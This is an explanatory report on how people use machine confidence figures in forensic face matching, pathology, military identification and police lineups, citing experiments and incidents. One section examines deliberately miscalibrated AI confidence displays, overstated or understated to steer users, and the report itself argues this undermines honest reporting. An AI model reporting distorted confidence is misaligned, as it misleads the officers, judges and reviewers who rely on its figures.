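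The highest likelihood ratio was about 27, for a pair on which 30 examiners answered "strong support" and 20 answered "support". On the European scale, "strong support" starts at 1,000, and 27 is only "moderate". Aggadi and colleagues conclude from this and other tests that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The examiners in this test used a scale without numbers, so they may not have meant "strong" to imply a ratio of 1,000. The researchers also chose difficult pairs, and clear photographs might produce much higher ratios. But an officer who reads "strong support" can't tell whether the examiner had any measured ratio in mind.

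### Do people understand the ratio itself?

Researchers can test this by asking people for their odds before and after they hear the evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the *effective likelihood ratio*, the weight people gave the evidence. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a suspect is guilty (odds of 1 to 4), and a 50 per cent chance after learning of a match (odds of 1 to 1). His effective ratio is 4, even if the laboratory reported a likelihood ratio of 200.

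Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which people received numerical ratios. People usually gave higher ratios more weight. However, this may happen mainly when the two ratios fall on opposite sides of a point somewhere between 100 and 450, as if people sorted evidence into only two classes. People's beliefs about the type of evidence also affect how much weight they give a ratio. In one experiment, they gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than when it came from a shoe print.

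Random-match probabilities, which state how often a stranger would match, also confuse some people. In another experiment, 18 per cent of the people who compared two such figures thought "1 in 100,000" was stronger evidence than "1 in 10 million". Morrison and colleagues conclude that research has not yet established the best way to present a likelihood ratio. None of the studies tested a verbal version of the ratio itself, such as "much more probable if the pictures show the same person".

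The format may also matter less in a full report than in a short experiment. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, describes a study by Bali and Martire in which lay people read an entire expert report. Whether the report stated its conclusion as a ratio, a random-match probability, a verbal term or a plain categorical statement made no significant difference to their assessments. This weakens the case for replacing ratios with simpler but less accurate statements, though it doesn't show that people understood any of the formats well.

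*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends giving the number before any verbal equivalent and suggests a short table of examples to show how the ratio changes different starting odds. The table for the hotel match could look like this.

| Odds before the comparison | Odds after a ratio of 200 | Probability that it is him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 1 to 100 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
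| 1 to 10 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 99.5% |

An officer who reads this table can see that the same match may be weak or nearly conclusive. That should make him less likely to mistake the ratio for the odds of guilt, though he still has to choose the right row.

### Do calibrated percentages change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibrating probabilities made little difference on its own to the people who used them. In one task, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the probability that each borrower would repay. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

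Recalibration cut the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for the rain forecasts, and from about 6 to less than 1 for the loan forecasts. But people's decisions followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

The researchers then changed the displayed numbers to allow for *prospect theory*, according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory describes the perceived probability w(p) as

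w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the displayed probability. Nizri and colleagues used a γ of 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans. With this value, people treat 90 per cent as if it were about 79 per cent, and 10 per cent as if it were about 17. The corrected display therefore pushed high figures up and low ones down. People's decisions followed these forecasts significantly more closely than the calibrated ones in both tasks, but they didn't report trusting the system more.

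A loan officer who copies every prediction also copies the mistakes, so following a forecast more closely doesn't necessarily mean deciding better. The rain task was also hypothetical, and the loan task offered bonuses of only a few cents. The study suggests that an accurate percentage may not change behaviour, but it doesn't show that police should see exaggerated percentages.

People can also fail to use the information a probability contains. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave visual puzzles to 100 people, in groups of 20. The AI got 60 per cent of the puzzles right. People who saw its probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5 per cent of its errors and got 60.5 per cent of the puzzles right, which was not significantly more than people who saw only its chosen answer.

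The researchers then applied a simple rule to the same responses, accepting the AI's answer when its top probability was well above its second and otherwise keeping the person's answer. This would have got 69.5 per cent right. The researchers worked out the rule afterwards, so it may do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests that the probabilities held information people had missed. In a second task, in which 80 people answered logic questions, showing probabilities again did no better than showing the answer alone (47 against 48.5 per cent).

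Some confidence figures do little to help people decide whether to accept an answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance. In one example, an AI was 93 per cent confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine was carbon, while another was 87 per cent confident of the right answer, nitrogen. Reviewers most need confidence figures to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when they disagree with the AI, and a good average over all cases can hide poor performance in those disagreements.

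### Learning what the machine's confidence means

A user who sees many results and their outcomes might learn to correct for a misleading confidence figure. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour an AI picked as the most common and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. They found out immediately whether each judgement was correct and earned a cent for each correct one.

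The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task. In the ordinary version, people did best by accepting answers with confidence above 50 per cent. The best cutoff was 75 per cent for the overconfident AI and 25 per cent for the underconfident one. In the reversed version, low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
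|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence very well. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44 per cent of those who saw it never learned to use it well, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups. This matters for face recognition because some systems report distances, where a lower number means a closer match, instead of similarities.

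Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people convert the AI's confidence c into their own estimate v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is how strongly people respond to differences in its confidence. After each trial, people adjust both in proportion to their error. At a stated confidence of 50 per cent the last term is zero, so only b matters. People facing the overconfident AI began with a b of 0.62, so they expected it to be right 65 per cent of the time at that level. By the end b was −1.9 and they expected it to be right 13 per cent of the time, though it was almost never right.

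Police have far less opportunity to learn this way. Li and Steyvers's participants saw about 25 AI errors in nine minutes. About one in 200 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition is false. At that rate, an officer who handled 50 alerts would have nearly an 80 per cent chance of seeing no false ones, and would need to handle about 5,000 to see 25.

Investigators who search old footage also find out late whether a match was correct. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Robert Dillon ten months after the match, and by then an investigator could have acted on many other matches. Even then, the investigator would have learned about only one score on one picture. He might also blame the witness or the warrant procedure for the mistake and not change his view of the software.

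Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback were late or missing, and they did not test whether what people learned transfers to other tasks. An officer who had learned to interpret scores on sharp photographs could misjudge scores on blurred ones, or scores from the next version of the software. Having a laboratory calibrate the scores in advance is therefore much safer than expecting officers to correct them from experience.

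### Fitting the machine's confidence to the user's

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can mislead someone who already has an opinion about the case. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) builds on a theory that explains why in terms of how the machine's confidence relates to the confidence the person had before seeing it.

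Suppose an officer judges each of 400 pairs of faces before seeing the machine's percentage for that pair. He tends to be confident when both faces have the same kind of beard, which makes strangers look alike. The table gives invented counts of the true matches in each group of 100 pairs.

| | Machine reports 60% | Machine reports 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer doubtful | 90 | 90 |
| Officer confident | 30 | 70 |

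The machine is perfectly calibrated, because 120 of the 200 pairs in the first column are true matches, as are 160 of the 200 in the second. But if the officer should act only when a true match is at least 85 per cent likely, he should act when he is doubtful and hold back when he is confident. Hardly anyone would do that. He is more likely to act when both he and the machine are confident, and he will then be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

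Machine and human confidence are *aligned* if the chance of a true match never falls when both rise or stay the same. In symbols, with h for the human's confidence and b for the machine's,

P(match | h, b) ≤ P(match | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

In the example, the developer could achieve this by calibrating the machine separately for the two kinds of case. It would report 90 per cent whenever the officer was doubtful, and 30 or 70 per cent when he was confident. The simple rule of acting at 85 per cent or more would then be correct. An aligned machine's report can therefore contradict the user's judgement, as it does here when his confidence is misplaced.

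Corvelo Benz and colleagues also show that alignment can make the best rule easier to learn. With four levels of human confidence and ten of machine confidence, a learner may have to learn the right action for each of 40 combinations. If the two are aligned, the learner needs to find only four cutoffs, one for each level of human confidence. In the worst case, the total loss from mistakes over T decisions grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of human and machine levels. With perfect alignment, the loss can be kept from growing faster than √(H × T × log T), regardless of the number of machine levels.

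They tested this on data from two earlier studies. In one, 703 people played a card game with AI advice. In the other, 471 people judged paintings, sarcasm, people's incomes and photographs of cities. Alignment was imperfect in every task, but algorithms that assumed it still learned with smaller losses than one that did not, except on the income task. These were simulations on people's recorded answers, so they don't show that people themselves would learn faster. An earlier analysis of the card game did find that people made better decisions when alignment was closer.

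Face matching may suit this approach, because people's judgments of which faces are alike often differ from a machine's. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.54 between human and machine similarity ratings for matching pairs. But alignment requires reviewers to record their own confidence first, and adjusting the machine requires enough past cases where the truth is known. The learning theory also assumes that users discover the right answer whatever they decide, which doesn't happen when an operator rejects a candidate and nobody investigates further.

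Making the machine's percentage depend on the reviewer's confidence would also create a legal difficulty, because two reviewers could receive different figures for the same pair of photographs. A court would need to know that the percentage described the machine and reviewer combined.

### Should a display misstate confidence on purpose?

If people misuse accurate confidence figures, a developer could distort the figures to produce better decisions. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating the AI's confidence in its advice made people's final answers more accurate. This is plausible when people trust a good system too little, as Carragher and Hancock's participants did.

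*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a benefit from the opposite distortion. Its 300 novice participants estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and were told the correct answer after each. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's answer after each, and finally judged 180 without help.

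The AI was about 94 per cent accurate, and the researchers displayed its answers in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for that accuracy. A second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". In the final test, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and real frequencies, fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041.

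The novices had started out overconfident. Nearly half of their estimates were at most 10 per cent or at least 90 per cent, though they classified only about 70 per cent of cells correctly. The cautious AI seems to have taught them to be less certain in general. They did not learn which cells deserved more doubt, and their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did.

This experiment measured what people did after the AI was removed, so it can't show that distorted confidence improves team decisions. Together with Vodrahalli's result, it suggests that the best distortion depends on who reads the number and why. An exaggerated figure may help a user who ignores good advice, and an understated one may help train an overconfident novice. A police match passes through several people with different habits, so no single distortion would suit them all. If a developer displays 95 per cent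 for matches that are correct 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer who distrusts machines might make better choices. But a judge who later reads 95 per cent in a warrant application would expect 5 false matches in every 100 when there are really 20.

Distortion also undermines honest reporting. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects secret misreporting and argues that the accurate probability should stay available and that any altered version should be labelled with its purpose. That is reasonable for a training exercise. In casework, an open distortion might soon lose its effect, because Li and Steyvers's participants quickly learned to discount an overconfident AI. Where feedback is too rare for users to learn this, they would keep relying on the false figure without discovering the harm it does. Displaying both figures would not solve the problem, because an officer who wanted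 a warrant could quote the higher one.

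## What changes when the decision must be made in seconds?

In most of the face-matching experiments described so far, people could look for as long as they liked. A passport officer has about a minute, and a soldier who sees an armed figure may have only a few seconds. A machine's advice might be more useful under time pressure, because people match faces less accurately when they hurry. It might also be more dangerous, because they have less chance to notice the machine's mistakes. Good evidence supports the benefit, while the danger is plausible but harder to measure.

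### Two seconds to look at two faces

Hua and colleagues tested both possibilities with 129 American adults. Each person judged 78 pairs of faces, half of them true matches, in three blocks. The faces disappeared after 2 seconds in one block, 5 in another and 10 in the third. People then answered "same" or "different" and said whether they were guessing, fairly sure or certain. Next they saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

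The system's answers raised average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, which was still well below the system's own accuracy. The table's figures for unaided accuracy follow from the researchers' published averages.

| Viewing time | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system's answer | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
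| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points when they worked alone, but by only about 2 when they had the system's help. They also changed more answers when they had seen the faces briefly. Their first answers were wrong more often, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to switch. The increase in changed answers therefore doesn't necessarily show that they trusted the system more.

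Switching to the system's answer usually helped. Across the experiment, people adopted 1,513 correct answers from the system and 138 wrong ones. But they were only slightly more likely to switch when the system was right than when it was wrong. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that they switched in about half of the disagreements when it was right and in about 40 per cent when it was wrong. People who had been guessing switched to a wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, while those who had been certain did so 7 per cent of the time.

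Hua and colleagues expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, its answer reduced the share of correct judgements by 44 per cent after a 2-second look, 45 per cent after 5 seconds and 31 per cent after 10. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each block, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The results of an earlier version with easier faces followed the predicted pattern but were not significant either, perhaps because people did so well unaided that the system had little to add.

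The experiment limited how long people could look at the faces but didn't limit how long they could think. The faces were gone by the time the system's answer appeared, so nobody could check the answer against them. An officer at a passport desk can look again if the queue is short enough, which might make a wrong answer easier to catch.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Professionals also seem to rely on a machine somewhat more when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each session, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The study used a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images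 and often far off on the rest.

The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's figure:

reliance = |F − I| ÷ (|F − I| + |F − A|)

Here I is the estimate the person makes alone, A is the AI's estimate and F is the person's final estimate. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20 per cent, the AI's estimate is 40 per cent and the pathologist settles on 30 per cent, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The effect was real but small, since in the same example this difference would raise the final estimate from 29.6 to 30.8 per cent.

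Some of it may be variation between estimates rather than reliance. The two estimates were made two weeks apart, and the measure counts any change between them, even one away from the AI. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one attempt to the next, which would raise the figure even if the AI had no more influence.

Wrong AI estimates misled people equally often with and without the countdown. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which someone's own estimate was on the correct side of that threshold but their final estimate, made after seeing a wrong AI estimate, was on the wrong side. There were 19 such cases in 280 under each condition, about 7 per cent. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference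 could easily be chance.

In both experiments, the machine's influence rose modestly, but people did not clearly accept more of its errors. Other work is less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance.

### Friend, foe or no reply

Soldiers have a harder problem, because the aid they use may be unable to recognise an enemy at all. An *identify-friend-or-foe* system sends a coded query, and a friendly unit's transponder answers it. If no reply comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. A Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado after receiving no reply from it.

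As with a face match, the chance that someone who doesn't reply is a friend depends on the base rate. Suppose one friendly transponder in ten fails and enemies never reply. If half the people a soldier meets are friends, 9 per cent of those who don't reply are friends. If nine in ten are friends, that rises to 47 per cent.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an identification aid is. In a simulation, 24 people decided whether to shoot at targets, with and without an aid that answered "friend" or "unknown". The researchers varied how often "unknown" meant an enemy and told half the participants the figure. Those who knew it adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience.

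In a real battle, an identification aid's reliability would change as units moved, so somebody would have to keep the reported figure up to date. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) displayed the aid's reliability on screen during the task. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol combined its answer with its reliability than when the two appeared separately. This makes sense because somebody with only a few seconds may never look at a second symbol.

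People can also give a confidence figure more weight because of its supposed source. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people a target-detection aid with a displayed confidence of 75, 50 or 25 per cent, and varied whether the aid was an "expert" or a "novice". People were more willing to comply when an expert aid's confidence was high.

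### A map that is ten seconds old

Armies also try to prevent friendly fire by giving soldiers a map of where their own side is. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) compared a hand-held map of this kind with a transponder aid, a light on the rifle that turned blue for a friend. The 24 participants, who were students and staff of a Canadian defence laboratory and other volunteers, guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and participants had to shoot the enemies and spare the friends. They did this with no aid, with the light, and with the map.

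Both aids greatly reduced shots at friends and slightly increased hits on enemies, and neither was clearly better overall. But when participants were unsure, they tended to shoot if they had the map and to hold fire if they had the rifle light or no aid.

In a second experiment, another 24 people used the map with a 10-second delay. They hit about as many enemies as before but shot significantly more friends. Warning them about the delay made no difference. A friend who has walked for 10 seconds is standing where the map shows nobody, and a soldier may take the empty spot as proof that the figure is an enemy. Real systems of this kind typically lagged by several minutes, according to Bryant and Smith.

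Volunteers in pilot studies had been very reluctant to fire, so the researchers told participants that enemies who got past would attack an orphanage. This instruction probably made participants shoot more often overall, but it doesn't explain why they shot more friends when the map was late.

A warning about the delay failed even though disclosing an aid's reliability had helped in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Perhaps people can respond to a warning that an aid is often wrong by being more careful with every target. To correct for a delay, they would have to work out where each friend had moved since the last update, which is very hard to do while deciding whether to fire.

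Old information may have had far worse consequences in Iran. During the first days of the US-Israeli war that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Palantir's Maven targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains unsettled.

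If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, a confidence figure would not have revealed the problem. A system could correctly match a building in a new image to its records with 99 per cent confidence, while the records describe how the building was used years ago. The officer would need to see the date of the record and whether anybody had checked it since.

### Alarms with more than two levels

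A *graded alarm* shows how likely a threat is, while an ordinary alarm only goes off or stays silent. The extra levels could help an operator who doesn't have time to check every alarm. Suppose 100 alarms include 20 real threats, and she has time to check 25. If all the alarms look alike, she will find 5 threats on average. If the system marks 25 alarms as "likely" and 16 of those are real, she can check those 25 and find 16.

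Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, had people do a tracking task while watching numbers for a signal. An automatic monitor warned them of possible signals, using colours or spoken words to show how likely each one was. The researchers found that these graded warnings could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load.

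A later experiment, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), also found that graded alarms worked better than yes-or-no alarms. People trusted them more, followed them more often and did better at both of their tasks. Some participants could check an alarm against the raw data before responding. This helped them judge either kind of alarm, but with yes-or-no alarms the checking took time away from their other task. With graded alarms it did not, presumably because people could save their checks for the doubtful ones.

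The advantage may be smaller when there is only one target and no time to check. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 serving US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed results from 29. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to call it friendly or enemy from the camouflage pattern while also watching nearby windows for civilians. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to decide.

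In one condition the headset drew a plain box around the figure. In the other two it added an estimate of the threat, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. Eight filled dots meant an estimate of about 80 per cent. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

Neither graded display clearly reduced errors, but both changed the kind of errors soldiers made about distant figures whose camouflage was unmixed. With the plain box, about 18 per cent of "enemy" calls and 38 per cent of "friendly" calls were wrong, which fits soldiers' training to avoid shooting their own side. With the dots, the figures were 33 and 37 per cent, so soldiers were barely more careful about calling somebody an enemy than a friend. That extra care also disappeared with the bar.

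These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern is worrying because soldiers seem to have relied on the display most when it was least accurate. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the display more when the figure was hard to see, and its accuracy was lowest at a distance. For nearby figures, soldiers kept their usual caution whichever display they had.

Explaining the machine's reasoning is unlikely to solve this. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, argue that explanations written for later study are poorly suited to urgent work in a headset. A display could instead withhold its estimate until the target is close enough for the estimate to be useful. Nobody seems to have tested this with soldiers, and it would help little if they had to act before the estimate appeared.

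### What the crew of the Vincennes saw

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the US Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. For much of that time he was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

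Tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The investigators thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters, because an operator had left his equipment querying that area after the airliner took off.

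A better confidence figure from the machine would not have corrected these reports, because people, not the machine, had identified the aircraft as an F-14. Once somebody had used that label over the ship's internal circuit, others interpreted later events with it in mind. For example, the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. An attacker might stay silent, but so might an airline crew who did not realise that the warnings were meant for them.

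The display made the mistake about altitude harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an officer had to read it as a number on a small separate display and compare it with earlier numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. That is easy with a minute to spare but much harder during a gunfight. The investigation led to a recommendation that the Navy consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

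### Why the Patriot crews had so little time

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Eleven days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Nathan White, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically. This suited the attacks it was designed for, in which a crew might face many missiles at once. But in Iraq there were only nine engagements with ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friends to enemies at about 4,000 to 1.

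At that ratio, if one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to answer a query, there would be about 40 such aircraft for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. But in a heavy attack, a crew that stopped to check each track might let a missile through, so it makes sense for the degree of automation to depend on the kind of attack the crew expects.

### Who set the deadline?

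Nobody on the ground can extend the deadline set by an incoming missile, but many other deadlines come from an organisation, which can change them by hiring more people or accepting a longer queue. Time targets at passport control, for example, reflect how many travellers arrive and how many officers are on duty. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about pathologists, whose time pressure in practice comes from their caseload rather than a countdown.

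Giving officers more time for doubtful cases may add little to the average check. Suppose a passport check takes 60 seconds on average. If officers spent five more minutes on the most doubtful traveller in every 20, the average would rise by only 15 seconds. A match score close to the threshold could help pick out that traveller. Setting a fixed time for a whole queue might not achieve this, even though it lets officers spend longer on difficult cases. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a time limit for a whole batch of faces did more harm than a limit on each pair.

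The time limit for deciding to strike a building usually comes from the commander's plan, because a building isn't approaching anyone as a missile would be, though there are exceptions, such as a launcher about to fire from inside. The figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours in Iran averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, and some targets may have been chosen long before the war, so we can't tell from it how long anyone spent on the school in Minab. An official account would need to establish that and who could have delayed the strike.

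Even when events set the deadline, an organisation decides how much work to leave for the final minute. Detecting a target earlier does not always help, because sensors can now detect targets much further away than they can identify them, as Bryant and Smith point out. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment, argues that preventing friendly fire requires both better identification and better tactical knowledge. Organisations can prepare much of that knowledge in advance. The Navy could have put altitude on the Vincennes's large screen before the ship sailed, and ground crews can test a transponder before an aircraft takes off.

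Police searching old footage rarely face either kind of urgent deadline. The investigator in Robert Dillon's case had more than seven months to ask McDonald's for the customer's account details before he applied for a warrant, but nothing in the procedure required him to.

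## Which lineup safeguards work for machine matches?

Police who search old footage usually have time to use the kinds of safeguards that protect suspects in eyewitness lineups. They could warn the reviewer that the culprit may be absent, mix in fillers, hide from the reviewer which person they suspect, show the faces one at a time, and record the reviewer's judgement before anyone comments on it. Researchers have tested fillers most thoroughly, with mixed results. The other safeguards take less work, but most of the evidence for them comes from studies of witnesses and fingerprint examiners.

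### A lineup in which everyone is a suspect

A candidate list works like a photo lineup without fillers. Police may investigate anyone the reviewer picks, and nothing exposes a wrong choice.

In *Face Matching Lineups*, a master's thesis by Yuen (2024), 541 students compared slightly blurred stills from mock crime videos with police-style photographs. They saw one photograph in half of the trials and six in the other half, and the culprit was present half the time. When the culprit was absent, students wrongly accepted the single photograph 20 per cent of the time, but picked somebody from the six 59 per cent of the time.

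Yuen calculates that if all six were suspects, as on a candidate list, 54 per cent of the picks would have been correct, compared with 82 per cent for single photographs. The 54 per cent figure leaves out wrong picks made when the culprit was present, and including them lowers it to about 45 per cent.

### Warning that the culprit may be absent

Warning witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup has a large effect. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023), written for Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit, describes a 1981 experiment in which students saw a man commit vandalism during a lecture and later viewed a lineup without him. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78 per cent picked somebody, compared with 33 per cent when the instructions said he might not be. A review of 22 studies found a smaller difference. When the culprit was absent,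 60 per cent of warned witnesses answered correctly, compared with 35 per cent of unwarned witnesses.

A similar warning would be easy to add above the candidate list in a face search, though it might make reviewers reject a few more true matches. Nobody seems to have compared lists with and without one. Yuen told students that suspects might be innocent and gave them a "no match" button, yet they still chose someone from most of the lineups without the culprit, so a warning alone will leave many errors.

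The warning may also come too late. Before the security guard in Williams's case saw the lineup, a detective told her that face recognition had produced a suspect. Another detective then gave her the standard warning, but Kovera argues that the first detective's comment had already influenced her. A reviewer who receives a candidate list similarly knows that the software has found somebody. A threshold, which can leave the list empty, may work better than a warning.

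### Fillers for fingerprints

In 2013 Wells, Wilford and Smalarz proposed the *filler-control method* for forensic comparisons. A fingerprint examiner normally compares a mark from the crime scene with one print, the suspect's. Under the new method, the examiner gets an *evidence lineup*, which mixes the suspect's print with others known not to match, and isn't told which print is the suspect's.

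The proposal had three aims. The first was to prevent bias. An examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed can't favour the suspect's print without knowing which one it is. The second was to reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, by showing when examiners pick fillers, so that a laboratory can estimate its error rate in real cases. The third was to make examiners less overconfident by letting them learn when they have picked a filler.

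The evidence for the first aim is fairly good. Contextual information can influence examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a 2006 study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Quigley-McBride and Wells (2017), in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination*, reported that evidence lineups removed this influence on judgements of the suspect's sample. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reported the same result with novices and fingerprints.

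Two experiments in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) produced poor results for the third aim. In the first, 347 students watched a short training video and then judged eight fingerprint marks each. Half the students compared each mark with the suspect's print alone. The others saw the suspect's print among three fillers and learned whenever they had picked a filler.

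| True situation | Student's answer | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect's print matches | Suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| | Filler | – | 40.8% |
| | No match | 32.3% | 20.7% |
| Suspect's print does not match | Suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| | Filler | – | 60.1% |
| | No match | 64.3% | 26.7% |

Adding fillers made a match to the suspect stronger evidence of guilt. The likelihood ratio rose from 1.9 (67.7 / 35.7) to 2.9 (38.5 / 13.2), because fillers reduced false matches to innocent suspects by 63 per cent but correct matches by only 43 per cent. If half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt after a match rises from 65 to 74 per cent.

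But adding fillers made "no match" weaker evidence of innocence. Without fillers, students gave this answer twice as often when the suspect was innocent as when he was guilty, compared with only 1.3 times as often with fillers. The extra prints gave students more chances to see a false resemblance, so they correctly answered "no match" much less often. Picking a filler was also weak evidence of innocence, because it mainly shows that the student thought the filler resembled the mark. Students picked fillers only 1.5 times as often when the suspect was innocent as when he was guilty.

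The choice of prints may partly explain the improvement in incriminating evidence. When the suspect was innocent, students picked each filler 20 per cent of the time on average but the suspect's print only 13 per cent, so the fillers seem to have looked more like the mark than the suspect's print did. If the wrong picks had been spread evenly over the four prints, the likelihood ratio would have been about 2.1, hardly better than without fillers. A second experiment, with 105 forensic science students, had the same general pattern and a larger improvement, from 2.2 to 4.6. Spreading the wrong picks evenly would reduce the 4.6 to 2.9.

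Fillers made the task much harder, but the students barely lowered their confidence. Their confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points with fillers and by less than 1 point without them. The published figures imply that fillers reduced accuracy from about 66 to 34 per cent, counting filler picks as errors when the suspect was innocent, but reduced average confidence only from about 66 to 62 per cent.

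They didn't improve with practice either, but they had little chance to learn from only eight marks. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI over 50 trials, with feedback after each one. The slight difference in wording between the two groups' confidence scales is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

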